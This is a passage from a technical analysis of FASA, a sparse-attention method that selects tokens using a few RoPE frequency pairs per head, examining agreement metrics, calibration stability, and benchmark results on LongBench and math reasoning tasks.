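Rank correlation is a worse measure for this purpose because it compares the order of all the tokens, and most of its value comes from thousands of tokens that get practically no attention from the head. Suppose a text has 4,000 tokens and a pair reproduces the head's ranking, except that the top 64 tokens trade places with the next 64. The standard (Spearman) rank correlation is 0.99995, although at K = 64 the pair has selected none of the right tokens. If the pair instead gets the top 64 right and puts the rest in random order, its agreement is 1 but its correlation is only about 0.05.

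Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of attention weights and is zero when they are identical. If p is the full head's weight on each token and q is the weight from the partial scores, the divergence is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the tokens. It is sensitive to the scale of the scores. In the earlier example with the cat and the mouse, the divergence is 0.46 for the partial sums and 0.02 once they are multiplied by 3, though every top-K set stays the same. KL divergence can therefore be high even when a pair selects the right tokens. It is better suited to training a selector, because it changes smoothly, unlike set overlap. *LongCat Sparse Attention* describes a token selector trained to minimise the divergence from the combined attention weights of all the heads.

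The most common alternative is recovered attention mass, which *Less Is More* (2025) calls attention recall. It is the share of the full head's attention weight that falls on the selected tokens. *LatentIndex* (2026) divides this by the weight of the head's true top-K set, so that a perfect selection scores 1 even if the head spreads its attention widely. Despite its name, the "overlap score" in *SALS* (2025) is also recovered mass, so its values of over 90% in most layers are not comparable with contextual agreement.

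Recovered mass is usually higher than plain overlap, because the tokens that a selector finds tend to be heavier than the ones it misses. The table of fifths gives a sense of the size of the difference. Its average, 67.5%, is the plain overlap. Now assume that the five groups of tokens hold 80%, 10%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the weight in the top-K set. If recovery within each group doesn't depend on weight, the recovered share of that weight is

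$$0.80(82.4) + 0.10(79.1) + 0.05(72.1) + 0.03(59.2) + 0.02(44.9) \approx 80.1\%.$$

If the weight were spread evenly, the two figures would be equal. In practice they can differ widely. In the LongCat case study, the selected tokens held 95 to 98% of the weight, but their overlap with the true top-K set was only about 56 to 66%.

Recovered mass also has a precise meaning for methods that select tokens and then compute exact scores for them. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, proved for exact top-K selection that

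$$\text{missing mass} = \mathrm{TV} = 1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}},$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of weight one would have to move to turn one set of weights into the other. The KL divergence here runs from the new weights to the original ones, because in the other direction it is infinite as soon as a token with any weight drops out. The identity also holds for an imperfect selection. If the selected tokens hold a share M of the original weight, the softmax divides each of their weights by M, which makes the divergence −log M and the distance 1 − M. For FASA's second stage, then, recovered mass and KL divergence contain the same information.

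Mass and overlap can still rank the same selectors differently. *SAS* (2026) compared a selector trained for the model's final performance with one trained to imitate full attention. The first recovered less mass within individual layers, but its selections, pooled across layers, overlapped more with those of full attention. Approximations with similar overlap can also lose very different amounts of attention weight. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) approximated single attention heads and measured both the overlap of the top three tokens and "regret", the attention weight lost by taking the approximation's top token instead of the head's. On one dataset, a Llama head and a Gemma head both had an overlap of about 75%, but regret was 0.006 for the Llama head and 0.068 for the Gemma head.

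The main weakness of recovered mass as a test of the hypothesis is that sinks distort it even more than they distort overlap. Four sinks make up only 6% of a top-64 set but may hold more than half of the weight, so a selector can recover most of the mass by finding them and little else. *Attention-Mass Condensation for Sparse Decoding* (2026) therefore reports distant tokens separately. In one layer of a small Qwen model, a fixed base of tokens held about 80% of the weight. A simple selector recovered 92.3% of the total weight, and the best possible selection of the same kind recovered 92.5%. For distant tokens alone, the figures were 53.8% and 60.3%. In deeper layers, the selector came close to the best possible result even for distant tokens, but the model still did badly at retrieval and at generating text.

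Part of the explanation may be that tokens with equal weights aren't equally important. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that missing a token with information about the answer does more harm than missing one that repeats information available elsewhere. Neither overlap nor recovered mass distinguishes between these two kinds of token.

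## How closely a few pairs match the full head in tested models

The most direct test of the hypothesis is a single table in the FASA paper, in which Wang and colleagues report the agreement of whole groups of pairs. Each head has 64 pairs, and each group consists of the ones that calibration ranked highest. These are the average results in percent, along with three ways of choosing tokens that don't use pairs at all:

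| K | Random tokens | Stream | SnapKV | Best 8 pairs | Best 10 pairs | Best 12 pairs | Best 14 pairs | Best 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 37.9 | 43.0 | 46.4 | 49.7 | 52.4 | 55.3 |
| 256 | 3.6 | 26.8 | 40.9 | 49.4 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 59.7 |
| 512 | 6.4 | 24.4 | 41.9 | 54.3 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| 768 | 19.1 | 26.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
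| 1,024 | 25.5 | 30.7 | 49.5 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
| 2,048 | 51.1 | 53.9 | 66.6 | 76.1 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 80.2 | 81.4 |

Selecting tokens with sixteen pairs, a quarter of the head, recovers about 35 of the full head's top 64 tokens and 153 of its top 256. This is far better than chance, but the selection is still quite different, with lower-scoring tokens replacing four in ten of the head's top 256.

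Wang and colleagues don't say which model or texts these figures come from, or how much they vary between heads. An average of 59.7% could mean that all heads match moderately well, or that half match at 95% and the other half at about 24%. In the second case, the hypothesis would be nearly right for some heads and wrong for the rest.

### Chance and simpler rules

After the correction for chance given earlier, using the table's own figures for random tokens, the results are:

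| K | Stream | SnapKV | Best 8 pairs | Best 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 33.1 | 36.6 | 41.8 | 54.4 |
| 256 | 24.1 | 38.7 | 47.5 | 58.2 |
| 512 | 19.2 | 37.9 | 51.2 | 60.3 |
| 768 | 9.1 | 32.5 | 49.1 | 59.1 |
| 1,024 | 7.0 | 32.2 | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| 2,048 | 5.7 | 31.7 | 51.1 | 62.0 |

The corrected agreement of 16 pairs stays between 54% and 62% at every K. The odd figures for random tokens, which don't grow in proportion to K, hardly affect this. If all the texts had about 4,000 tokens, random selection should find 1.6%, 6.4% and 12.8% at the three smallest values of K, and the corrected agreement of 16 pairs would be 54.6%, 56.9% and 57.3%. (The 6.4% listed for K = 512 is the right value for K = 256, so someone may have put it in the wrong place.)

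Comparing the pairs with Stream helps show how much of their match sinks and recent tokens could explain. Xiao and colleagues proposed Stream, also called StreamingLLM, in their paper on attention sinks. At K = 64, sinks and recent tokens could account for a good part of what the pairs find. At K = 2,048, Stream keeps roughly the newer half of the text and does hardly better than chance, so the head's top 2,048 tokens are spread almost evenly over the newer and older halves. The 16 pairs still find 81.4% of those tokens, and recency can explain little of that.

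SnapKV is a stronger baseline. It keeps the tokens that received the most attention from the last 32 tokens of the prompt. Wang and colleagues also had it repeat the selection at intervals during long answers. SnapKV does not use the current query, yet its corrected agreement is 32 to 39%, so a fair share of a head's selection can be predicted from the attention of earlier queries. Agreement is higher for 16 pairs, probably at least partly because that method uses the current query.

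But the comparison is somewhat unfair to SnapKV, which pools scores over seven neighbouring tokens. Pooling tends to keep whole phrases, which may help the model but lowers the overlap with an exact list of top tokens. A better comparison would be with a method that also uses the current query and reads about as much data as 16 pairs. SparQ does this, but Wang and colleagues compare FASA with SparQ only on benchmark scores.

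### No clear cutoff

The group table also shows how much each additional pair contributes. At K = 256, the best eight pairs reach 49.4%, or about 6.2 points per pair. The next eight add 1.3 points each. All 64 together must reach 100%, so the remaining 48 add an average of 0.8 points each. A few pairs count for much more than the others, but the curve is nearly straight after the first eight. These figures don't show that the useful pairs end at 16, and the 48 pairs left out together account for 40% of the selection.

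This may be partly because Wang and colleagues test each pair alone when choosing the groups. A search that tests pairs together might reach high agreement sooner. *EliteKV* (2025) uses such a search for a related problem, finding the pairs whose rotation matters most to a head's scores. In each round, it tries each remaining pair and adds the one that brings the scores closest to the originals. Choosing 16 pairs takes 16 rounds, but the software can process all heads at the same time. Using the same approach to maximise top-K agreement would show how much of the missing 40% comes from poor choices of pairs.

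### How rare strong pairs are

Wang and colleagues originally supported their claim of sparsity mainly with heatmaps. Each heatmap has one row per head and one column per pair, and each cell's colour shows the pair's average agreement with the head at K = 256. Most cells are dark, with a few bright vertical bands. In the example on their slides, from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, the colour scale ends at about 0.5, so even the brightest pairs match only about half of the head's selection.

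One ICLR reviewer rated the paper's soundness as poor, partly because showing a couple of heatmaps from different models and layers "raises concerns about selective presentation". In reply, Wang and colleagues counted strong and weak pairs in ten models. Their percentages are in the second and fourth columns below. Multiplying by 64 gives the averages per head:

| Model | Pairs above 0.4 | Per head | Pairs below 0.15 | Pairs per head at 0.15 or more |
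|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54% | 0.35 | 89.6% | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68% | 0.44 | 89.6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.68% | 0.44 | 92.7% | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17% | 0.11 | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.27% | 0.17 | 94.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 0.65% | 0.42 | 90.5% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.52% | 0.33 | 91.2% | 5.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.79% | 0.51 | 89.5% | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.76% | 0.49 | 90.2% | 6.3 |
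| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.67% | 0.43 | 90.9% | 5.8 |

The reviewer raised the paper's score from 4 to 6 but still thought the table insufficient by itself, and suggested plotting the whole distribution of agreement for several layers and models. Wang and colleagues then made such plots for six models. They reported that about 90% of pairs or more were below 0.15 in every model and that fewer than 0.5% were above 0.4. (The second figure doesn't fit their own table, where eight of the ten models exceed 0.5%.)

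Low agreement is the norm in all ten models, which largely addresses the concern that the heatmaps were hand-picked. The counts also complicate the hypothesis. Llama-3.1-8B averages 0.44 strong pairs per head, so at least 56% of its heads have none, and the share is higher if some heads have two or more. In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 89% of heads have none. A typical head therefore does not have a few pairs that each reproduce most of its token selection.

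FASA nevertheless keeps 16 pairs in every head. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 6.7 pairs per head have an agreement of 0.15 or more, so at least nine of the 16 must usually be pairs that Wang and colleagues call non-dominant. In Qwen2.5-7B, at least 13 of the 16 must usually be non-dominant.

These weak pairs may still be useful. At K = 256, chance agreement is about 5% in a text of 5,000 tokens, so a pair at 14% is well above chance. Agreement also keeps rising between eight and 16 pairs, which suggests that weak pairs help when added together. The success of 16 pairs is therefore better evidence that a moderate number of mostly weak pairs can approximate a selection than that one or two strong pairs determine it.

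### Is the pattern universal?

One of Wang and colleagues' two claims of universality is that every RoPE model has a few pairs with high agreement and many with low agreement. Their evidence for this is good, but the ten models they tested come from only three families (Llama, Mistral and Qwen), and four are further-trained versions of others in the table or of their base models.

The other claim, that the roles of the frequencies "appear to be fundamental and predetermined" as a property of RoPE itself, is much harder to believe. Every head in a model has the same 64 frequencies, so if a pair's frequency determined its role, every head would have the same dominant pairs. But the paper's appendix reports that the dominant pairs vary a lot between layers and heads, and *EliteKV* also found different preferred pairs in different heads.

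The vertical bands in the heatmaps show that heads in one layer often favour the same pairs. But four heads share each set of keys in Llama-3.1-8B, so neighbouring rows of the heatmap are not independent and the bands are weaker evidence than they look.

Training also seems to change the pattern. The share of pairs with an agreement above 0.4 is 0.27% in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.65% in the version trained further for very long texts, and 0.76% in the version trained to reason at length. Some of the increase could come from pairs that moved just past the threshold, and Wang and colleagues consider the heatmaps of the first two models remarkably similar. But if RoPE alone determined the pattern, the share probably would not have more than doubled.

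*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) studied the effect of training more directly. It measured each frequency's energy, which is the squared size of the corresponding pair's contribution to the score, as a share of the head's total. The uneven use of frequencies emerged during training. In a small two-layer network trained on artificial data made of blocks, the width of the dependencies in the data determined which frequencies the network used, and wider dependencies led it to use slower pairs. This makes it likely that models trained on different data would rely on different pairs, although energy is not the same as agreement.

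Wang and colleagues told the ICLR reviewers that the sparsity is "an emergent property" of training, which contradicts the appendix. They also found a similar pattern in some heads of a model that doesn't use RoPE, so rotation can't be the only cause.

### Does the calibration text matter?

A separate question is whether the same head needs different pairs for different tasks. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* found that a trained model's use of frequencies was stable across inputs, which suggests that it doesn't. Wang and colleagues tested this by choosing the pairs separately on five datasets and comparing the resulting sets. The datasets were Qasper (questions about scientific papers), GovReport (summaries of government reports), NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts), and MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Five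 datasets give ten comparisons per model:

| Model | Lowest overlap | Average overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.5% | 79.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 65.5% | 74.9% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 76.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.6% | 77.4% | 98.4% |

These averages exclude each dataset's overlap with itself, which is always 100% and which Wang and colleagues include in their averages. Eight of the 40 comparisons fall below 70%, although Wang and colleagues say the overlap is consistently above that. The highest overlap in every model is between MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, which test nearly the same task. NarrativeQA differs most from the others, with an average overlap of 67 to 72% with them.

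All of these figures are far above the 25% expected by chance, so the sets are clearly related. However, some of the overlap could come from a tendency to select slow pairs in every head. If calibration picked 16 of the slowest 24 pairs at random for each set, two sets would share 67% of their pairs on average, about as much as the lowest figures in the table. Comparing the sets of different heads on the same dataset would show how much of the overlap comes from this general tendency, but Wang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

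However, some of the disagreement between datasets may be sampling noise. In the test of calibration size mentioned earlier, the sets selected using two and ten question-answer pairs overlapped by 81.7%, while those selected using six, eight and ten overlapped by 95 to 97%. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average overlap between different datasets is 79.0%, only slightly below 81.7%. If Wang and colleagues used similarly small samples for each dataset, the task itself could have quite a small effect.

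The single example used in the main long-document tests was probably too little to identify a stable set of pairs, but this may not matter much in practice. The pairs that change are probably near the cutoff, where agreement differs little from one pair to the next. Downstream scores support this, since their standard deviation was at most 1.4% of their average when Wang and colleagues calibrated on different datasets and tested on six question-answering tasks.

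### When the calibration text did matter

Wang and colleagues calibrated with a scientific-paper question for long documents but with a mathematics problem for the R1-Distill models, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The same reviewer pointed out that this seemed to contradict the claim that the task is irrelevant. Wang and colleagues replied that the choice depended on the model, not the task, because long-document questions often made these models give short answers without their usual reasoning.

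They then calibrated the models on Qasper and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The columns show accuracy in percent for different token budgets:

| Model | Calibration | 300 tokens | 500 tokens | 700 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Mathematics | 86.6 | 88.8 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
| | Qasper | 87.2 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Mathematics | 86.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 |
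| | Qasper | 79.8 | 84.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 62.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| | Qasper | 57.1 | 64.6 | 68.4 | 71.8 |

For the 14B model, the calibration text made no real difference. For the 32B model, Qasper calibration lowered the score by 6.6 points at the smallest budget, 300 tokens, which is unlikely to be chance with 500 problems. The model also lost 5.4 points at 500 tokens and 3.6 at 700, although Wang and colleagues call the drop a "minor exception" limited to 300 tokens. Qasper calibration also lowered the Llama model's score by about five points at 300 tokens. With GovReport calibration, the Llama model scored 60.4 at 500 tokens, compared with 68.8 after calibration on mathematics.

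At 1,000 tokens the differences almost disappear, as expected, because a selector with a large budget can rank an important token too low and still include it. A small budget is therefore a better test of whether two sets of pairs are equally good, and with a small budget they were not equally good in two of the three models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that short outputs produce different activations from long ones. If so, the best pairs depend partly on the task. Alternatively, the set calibrated on Qasper may be noisier because it is based on less data. Calibration averages over generated tokens, and the 32B model writes about 2,700 tokens for a typical MATH500 problem, whereas a short answer to a Qasper question supplies far fewer queries. Calibrating on enough Qasper answers to equal the length of one mathematical solution would help decide between the two explanations. If accuracy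 on mathematics recovered, the problem was too little data.

### Independent evidence

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the agreement measurements, although the FASA code is public. Several later papers cite FASA or study similar questions but measure other things. For example, Borbely and colleagues describe FASA as a method for choosing tokens, then test their own rule for dropping pairs at long distances.

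The closest result is in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, which, like FASA, comes partly from Alibaba. It reports over 90% recall in retrieval heads using 16 dimensions, half as many as in 16 pairs. These dimensions are learned mixtures of all the query and key dimensions before rotation, trained to imitate the head's attention weights. The recall figure probably refers to attention weight, so it isn't directly comparable with FASA's 59.7%. The result supports the idea that selection needs much less than the full dot product, at least in the 15% of heads that the method treats as retrieval heads, but it doesn't show that a fixed set of the original pairs is enough.

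*Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) removes one pair from a head's score and measures how much the attention weights change. This can detect pairs that matter only in combination, which FASA's calibration misses because it tests each pair alone. In the two layers the paper presents, the most important pairs formed a band of moderately slow frequencies. This is consistent with pairs contributing unequally, but the method measures changes in weights, so a pair could score highly without changing which tokens are in the top K.

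*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) also tests the effect of removing dimensions, in the retrieval heads of four models. It ranks dimensions by their speed of rotation and by the size of the weights that produce them, to see which ranking identifies the dimensions a head depends on. FASA chooses its pairs by measuring their agreement with the full head. Comparing all three methods on the same heads would show whether measuring agreement finds dimensions that the other two miss.

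## Why partial agreement on tokens can preserve a model's answers

Scores on long-document benchmarks hardly changed when Wang and colleagues used selections in every head that got about four in ten of the top 256 tokens wrong. *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026), which tested FASA as a baseline, found even lower agreement. FASA's selections matched only 48.9% of the true top-256 set in Llama-3.1-8B and 44.6% in a Gemma 4 model. With 2,048 tokens, the figures were 53.3% and 49.9%, compared with 81.4% in the FASA paper. Longer texts could explain much of that difference, because random selection alone would reach 51% agreement in the FASA paper's test.

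### Choosing with a few pairs, attending with all of them

FASA works in two stages each time the model generates a token. In each head, the first stage adds up the scores of the 16 pairs chosen in calibration and picks the tokens with the highest sums. The second stage fetches the complete keys and values of those tokens, computes their scores over all dimensions, and applies the softmax to only those scores. The selected tokens keep their original positions, so their rotations are the same as in full attention. FASA deletes nothing from the cache, so a token that a head misses now is still available to the next query.

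The first stage reads a quarter of each key and no values, or an eighth of the cache. In a text of 32,000 tokens, fetching 256 of them adds less than 1% of the cache. Wang and colleagues measured a speed-up of up to 2.56 times at 64,000 tokens, well below the eightfold speed-up that the reduction in data suggests.

The second stage also corrects half of the first stage's mistakes. Each time the first stage misses a top-K token, it selects a token outside the top K instead. The second stage gives this wrongly selected token its true weight, which is never more than the missed token's and is usually tiny, so only the omissions can do much harm.

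This repair is lost if the model uses the partial sums directly as attention scores, because a wrongly selected token then keeps the high score that got it selected. That may partly explain why performance collapsed when Wang and colleagues tried this, though they give no figures and don't mention rescaling the sums.

### Scores on long documents

The main test is LongBench, a collection of tasks such as answering questions, summarising and completing code, with texts of roughly 4,000 to over 100,000 tokens. Besides FASA and the full cache, Wang and colleagues tested an "oracle" that computes all the full-head scores and then attends only to the true top-K set. It saves no work, but it shows what a perfect selector could achieve. These are the averages over 15 tasks with a budget of 256 tokens, next to the agreement figures from the FASA paper for the same number of tokens:

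| Method | Agreement | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | | 42.2 | 47.8 | 47.4 | 48.7 |
| Oracle | 100% | 42.4 | 48.7 | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| FASA, 16 pairs | 59.7% | 41.5 | 47.9 | 47.8 | 48.2 |
| SnapKV | 40.9% | 37.0 | 42.6 | 44.0 | 45.0 |
| Stream | 26.8% | 31.8 | 31.9 | 26.7 | 38.8 |

Agreement matters, but with diminishing returns. Going from Stream to SnapKV adds 5 to 17 points, and going from SnapKV to FASA adds another 3 to 5. The remaining 40 percentage points of agreement, from FASA to the oracle, add less than one point in every model. The table is only suggestive because the methods also differ in other ways, but *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025) found the same pattern in a more controlled test, which held the number of tokens fixed and varied the overlap with the true top-K set. Task accuracy rose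 with overlap until it levelled off.

So at this budget, raising agreement above 60% may barely improve LongBench scores. The level of agreement beyond which scores stop improving much probably depends on the task and the budget. *CSAttention* reports that accuracy depends strongly on finding the true top tokens when a method keeps very few tokens.

The oracle sometimes beats the full cache, as in Qwen2.5-7B, where it leads by 0.9 points. More than half of that lead comes from a single task, where the score rose from 92.0 to 100. Wang and colleagues suggest that dropping irrelevant tokens removes a distraction. *Beyond Sparse Weights* (2026) proves that attending only to the top tokens can be more accurate than full attention in a simple model where one token holds the answer and the rest add noise. But on real tasks with an ordinary trained model, it found no statistically clear difference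 between the two.

### Long reasoning is harder

Comparing against the oracle splits the total loss into two parts. The oracle and FASA have the same budget and the same second stage, so the gap between them isolates selection error. The gap between the full cache and the oracle is the loss due to the budget, which even a perfect selector would incur, so only selection error counts against the hypothesis about pairs.

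On LongBench both parts are close to zero. They are much larger when the R1-Distill models reason their way through MATH500 or AIME24, the 2024 problems of a harder American competition. These are the results at the smallest budgets, with the two differences in the last columns:

| Test | Model | Full cache | Oracle | FASA | Cost of budget | Selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 300 tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.4 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
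| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 92.4 | 92.2 | 86.6 | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92.6 | 92.4 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 6.0 |
| AIME24, 500 tokens | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9 | 30.0 | 20.6 | 13.9 | 9.4 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 66.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 | −1.3 | 13.9 |
| | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.8 | 68.0 | 60.7 | 4.8 | 7.3 |

In five of the six rows, selection error accounts for the larger part of the accuracy loss. On MATH500, 300 well-chosen tokens are enough for nearly full accuracy, but the 16 pairs don't choose them well enough. The exception is the Llama model on AIME24, which loses 14 points even with a perfect selector.

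A larger budget helps some models more than others. With 1,000 tokens on AIME24, the Llama model scores 34.4 with FASA and 36.7 with the oracle. In the 14B Qwen model, FASA stays 4 to 8 points behind the oracle at every budget from 1,000 to 2,500 tokens. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) also measured how limiting the budget affects performance, using a different model (Qwen3-14B) and an oracle that selects whole blocks of tokens. It found no loss on any task at about 2,000 tokens, and some loss on AIME at about 1,000, mainly with the largest blocks.

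The FASA paper describes its AIME scoring inconsistently. In two places, it reports pass@1 based on 16 responses per question, which normally means the average share of correct responses. In another, it counts a question as solved if any of the 16 responses is correct, a far more lenient rule. The average is more likely, because AIME24 has 30 questions, so under the lenient rule every score from a single run would be a multiple of 3.3, and 43.9 and 20.6 are not. Some other scores, such as 0.7 for one baseline, don't fit an average over 16 responses either, but would fit an average over five. With so few questions, differences of a few points mean little. At 1,500 tokens, FASA even beats the oracle in the Llama model, by 40.2 to 37.3.

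Reasoning may suffer more because, according to *Less Is More*, small selection errors compound over thousands of steps. The paper tested two other selection methods and found that budgets large enough for finding a fact in a long prompt were too small for AIME24, where the share of attention weight the methods recovered fell steadily as the answer grew longer. FASA can recover a missed token at the next decoding step, but it can't undo a reasoning error the model has already written. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also wrote 30% more on AIME24 with FASA than with the full cache, about 17,200 tokens instead of 13,200. The extra length could come from mistakes and repeated attempts to correct them, though the oracle's answers were longer too, by 18%.

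### What the model has already read

Another difference between the two kinds of test may matter even more. Wang and colleagues processed every prompt with full attention and applied the selection only while the model generated its answer. Nearly all of the text in LongBench is in the prompt, so every head has already processed the whole document with all its pairs before FASA starts. The vectors of the last prompt tokens can then contain most of the information needed for the answer. The first token of the answer comes directly from this full-attention pass, so the selection can't affect it.

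The Stream baseline shows that a model can keep its score even when most tokens are dropped. In one LongBench task, the model must identify which of many passages a summary describes. With a budget of 256 tokens, Stream keeps only the first eight and the latest 248, so almost none of the passage text is available during generation. Llama-3.1-8B still scores 99.5, the same as with the full cache, so it has evidently computed the answer before generation begins. On the same task, Stream scores only 24.0 with Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2 with Mistral-7B, while FASA scores 99.5 and 98.0. Generation in those two models does depend on distant tokens, and the 16 pairs select them.

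Longer answers test selection better because the model generates more tokens while selection is active. When Llama-3.2-3B summarises government reports, its score falls from 33.5 with the full cache to 28.0 with FASA, although the oracle gets 32.6. The other three models in the LongBench table lose at most 1.6 points on this task. The mathematics tests rely on selection even more. Their prompts average under 170 tokens, so the models generated nearly everything in the cache themselves, with selection in every head. This is probably part of why FASA loses the most on these tests.

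Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity on books, encyclopedia articles and web pages, applying the selection before each prediction. FASA also stayed close to the full cache in these tests, which is good evidence that its success isn't only due to the prompt. But these tests kept 10 to 60% of the tokens, whereas 256 tokens are less than 1% of a long LongBench text.

None of this shows that the 16 pairs could also select tokens while the model processes its prompt. According to *The Sparse Frontier* (2026), models tolerate sparser attention during generation than during prompt processing, partly because prompt processing handles so many queries at once that choosing tokens separately for each is impractical.

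### Why the missing tokens may not matter

Even where generation does depend on the selection, several things could make 60% agreement good enough. The simplest is that the missed tokens carry little weight. Suppose the selected tokens hold a share M of the full attention weight. Let μ_in be the weighted average of their values, and μ_out the weighted average of the values left out. The full head's output is Mμ_in + (1 − M)μ_out, while FASA's second stage gives just μ_in. The error is therefore

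$$\|\text{full output} - \text{FASA output}\| = (1-M)\,\|\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}\| .$$

When a head attends to only some of its tokens, its output moves by a fraction of the distance between two attention-weighted averages, one of the selected tokens' value vectors and one of the missed tokens'. That fraction is the missed tokens' share of the full head's attention weight. Tzachristas and colleagues proved this for exact top-K selection, and the same algebra works for any selected set. If the missed tokens hold 5% of the weight, the output moves by 5% of the distance, regardless of how many tokens are missed.

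The evidence for this explanation is decent, but in FASA's case it is only indirect. *Kascade* (2025) found that the top 256 tokens hold 95% of the attention weight in almost all heads, so a perfect selection of that size leaves little out. FASA's selection is not perfect, but the tokens it misses may mostly rank near the cutoff, as they did for single dominant pairs. Wang and colleagues don't report how much weight their groups of 16 pairs recover, which would test the explanation directly.

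The second factor in the formula, the distance between the averages, can also be small. If several tokens carry the same information, their values may be similar, so a head can lose some of them without much effect. This is most likely in heads that spread their weight over many tokens. *Training-free sparse attention based on cumulative energy filtering* (2026) found that, in a video-generation model, low recall did little damage to the output when attention was spread out and more when it was concentrated.

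When some tokens are redundant, the true top-K set may not be the best choice. Suppose three tokens have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and values of 10, 10 and 0. The full output is 7.5. Keeping the top two tokens gives 10, because the third no longer pulls the average down. Keeping the first and third gives 6.2, which is closer to the full output even though only 50% of the selection agrees with the true top two.

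*When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough* (Mirzanejad, 2026) showed that this kind of interaction is common in real models. Mirzanejad removed each of 24 past positions on its own, measured exactly how much the model's prediction changed, and kept the four whose removal changed it most. In 164 of 180 cases across three models, another set of four was at least 10% better. The oracle in the FASA paper is therefore not a strict upper limit, and part of FASA's disagreement with it may be harmless or even useful, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

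Other heads could also compensate for a token that one head misses. Agreement is averaged over single heads, but a layer combines the outputs of all its heads, and the same information may reach the model through several of them. If four heads should all select the same token and each does so 60% of the time, at least one selects it 97% of the time, provided that their misses are independent. They probably aren't fully independent, because heads in the same layer often favour the same pairs. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by applying the selection to one head at a time and then to all of them together. If the combined loss were much larger than the sum of the separate losses, that would suggest that heads normally compensate for each other's misses.

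Finally, the benchmark may require only a few tokens. With oracle selection, 256 tokens per head are enough during generation on LongBench. *Kascade* similarly found that an oracle with 2.5% of the tokens matched full attention on 2WikiMultihopQA. But the MATH500 results show that even when a task requires few tokens, selecting the wrong ones can still hurt accuracy.

### More pairs or more tokens

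If FASA ranks an important token too low, there are two ways to get it back. More pairs make the ranking more accurate, while a larger budget lets in tokens further down the list. In their reply to an ICLR reviewer who asked why they used 16 pairs, Wang and colleagues varied the number of pairs with the budget fixed at 256. The scores are averages over four LongBench datasets, and the agreement figures are from the FASA paper's table for groups of pairs, which may come from a different model:

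| Pairs | Agreement at K = 256 | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.4% | 30.3 | 28.8 |
| 10 | 52.1% | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| 12 | 54.7% | 33.3 | 31.4 |
| 14 | 56.9% | 33.7 | 32.3 |
| 16 | 59.7% | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| All 64 (full cache) | | 34.1 | 33.5 |

Ten points of agreement change each model's score by about four points here. With 16 pairs, Mistral-7B matches the full cache and Qwen2.5-14B nearly does. The score difference makes it unlikely that LongBench is too easy to reveal bad selections. It also means that the success of 16 pairs doesn't carry over to much smaller groups, at least at this budget.

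The slides for the FASA paper show that a larger token budget can partly make up for a worse ranking. On MATH problems with the 14B R1-Distill model, the weakest setting, presumably the one with the fewest pairs, rises from 52.0 at 300 tokens to 79.0 at 600. The strongest rises from 87.2 to 91.0, close to the full cache's 92.4. On TREC, a question-classification task, the strongest setting matches the full cache with 100 tokens, while the weakest is still four points behind with 900.

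Whether using more pairs or a larger token budget requires reading less data depends on the length of the text, because the first stage reads its pairs for every token in the cache. Going from 16 pairs to eight avoids reading a sixteenth of the cache. At 32,000 tokens, this equals the complete keys and values of 2,000 tokens, so eight pairs with a budget of 2,256 would read about as much data as 16 pairs with 256. At 3,000 tokens, typical for a MATH500 solution, the saving equals fewer than 200 extra tokens. Adding 200 tokens to the weakest setting on MATH raises its score only to 72.4, still far below the strongest setting's score with 300. More pairs are clearly the better use of memory traffic at that length. A larger budget might be better for very long texts, but Wang and colleagues don't compare settings that read the same amount of data.

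## Why slowly rotating pairs would carry content over long distances

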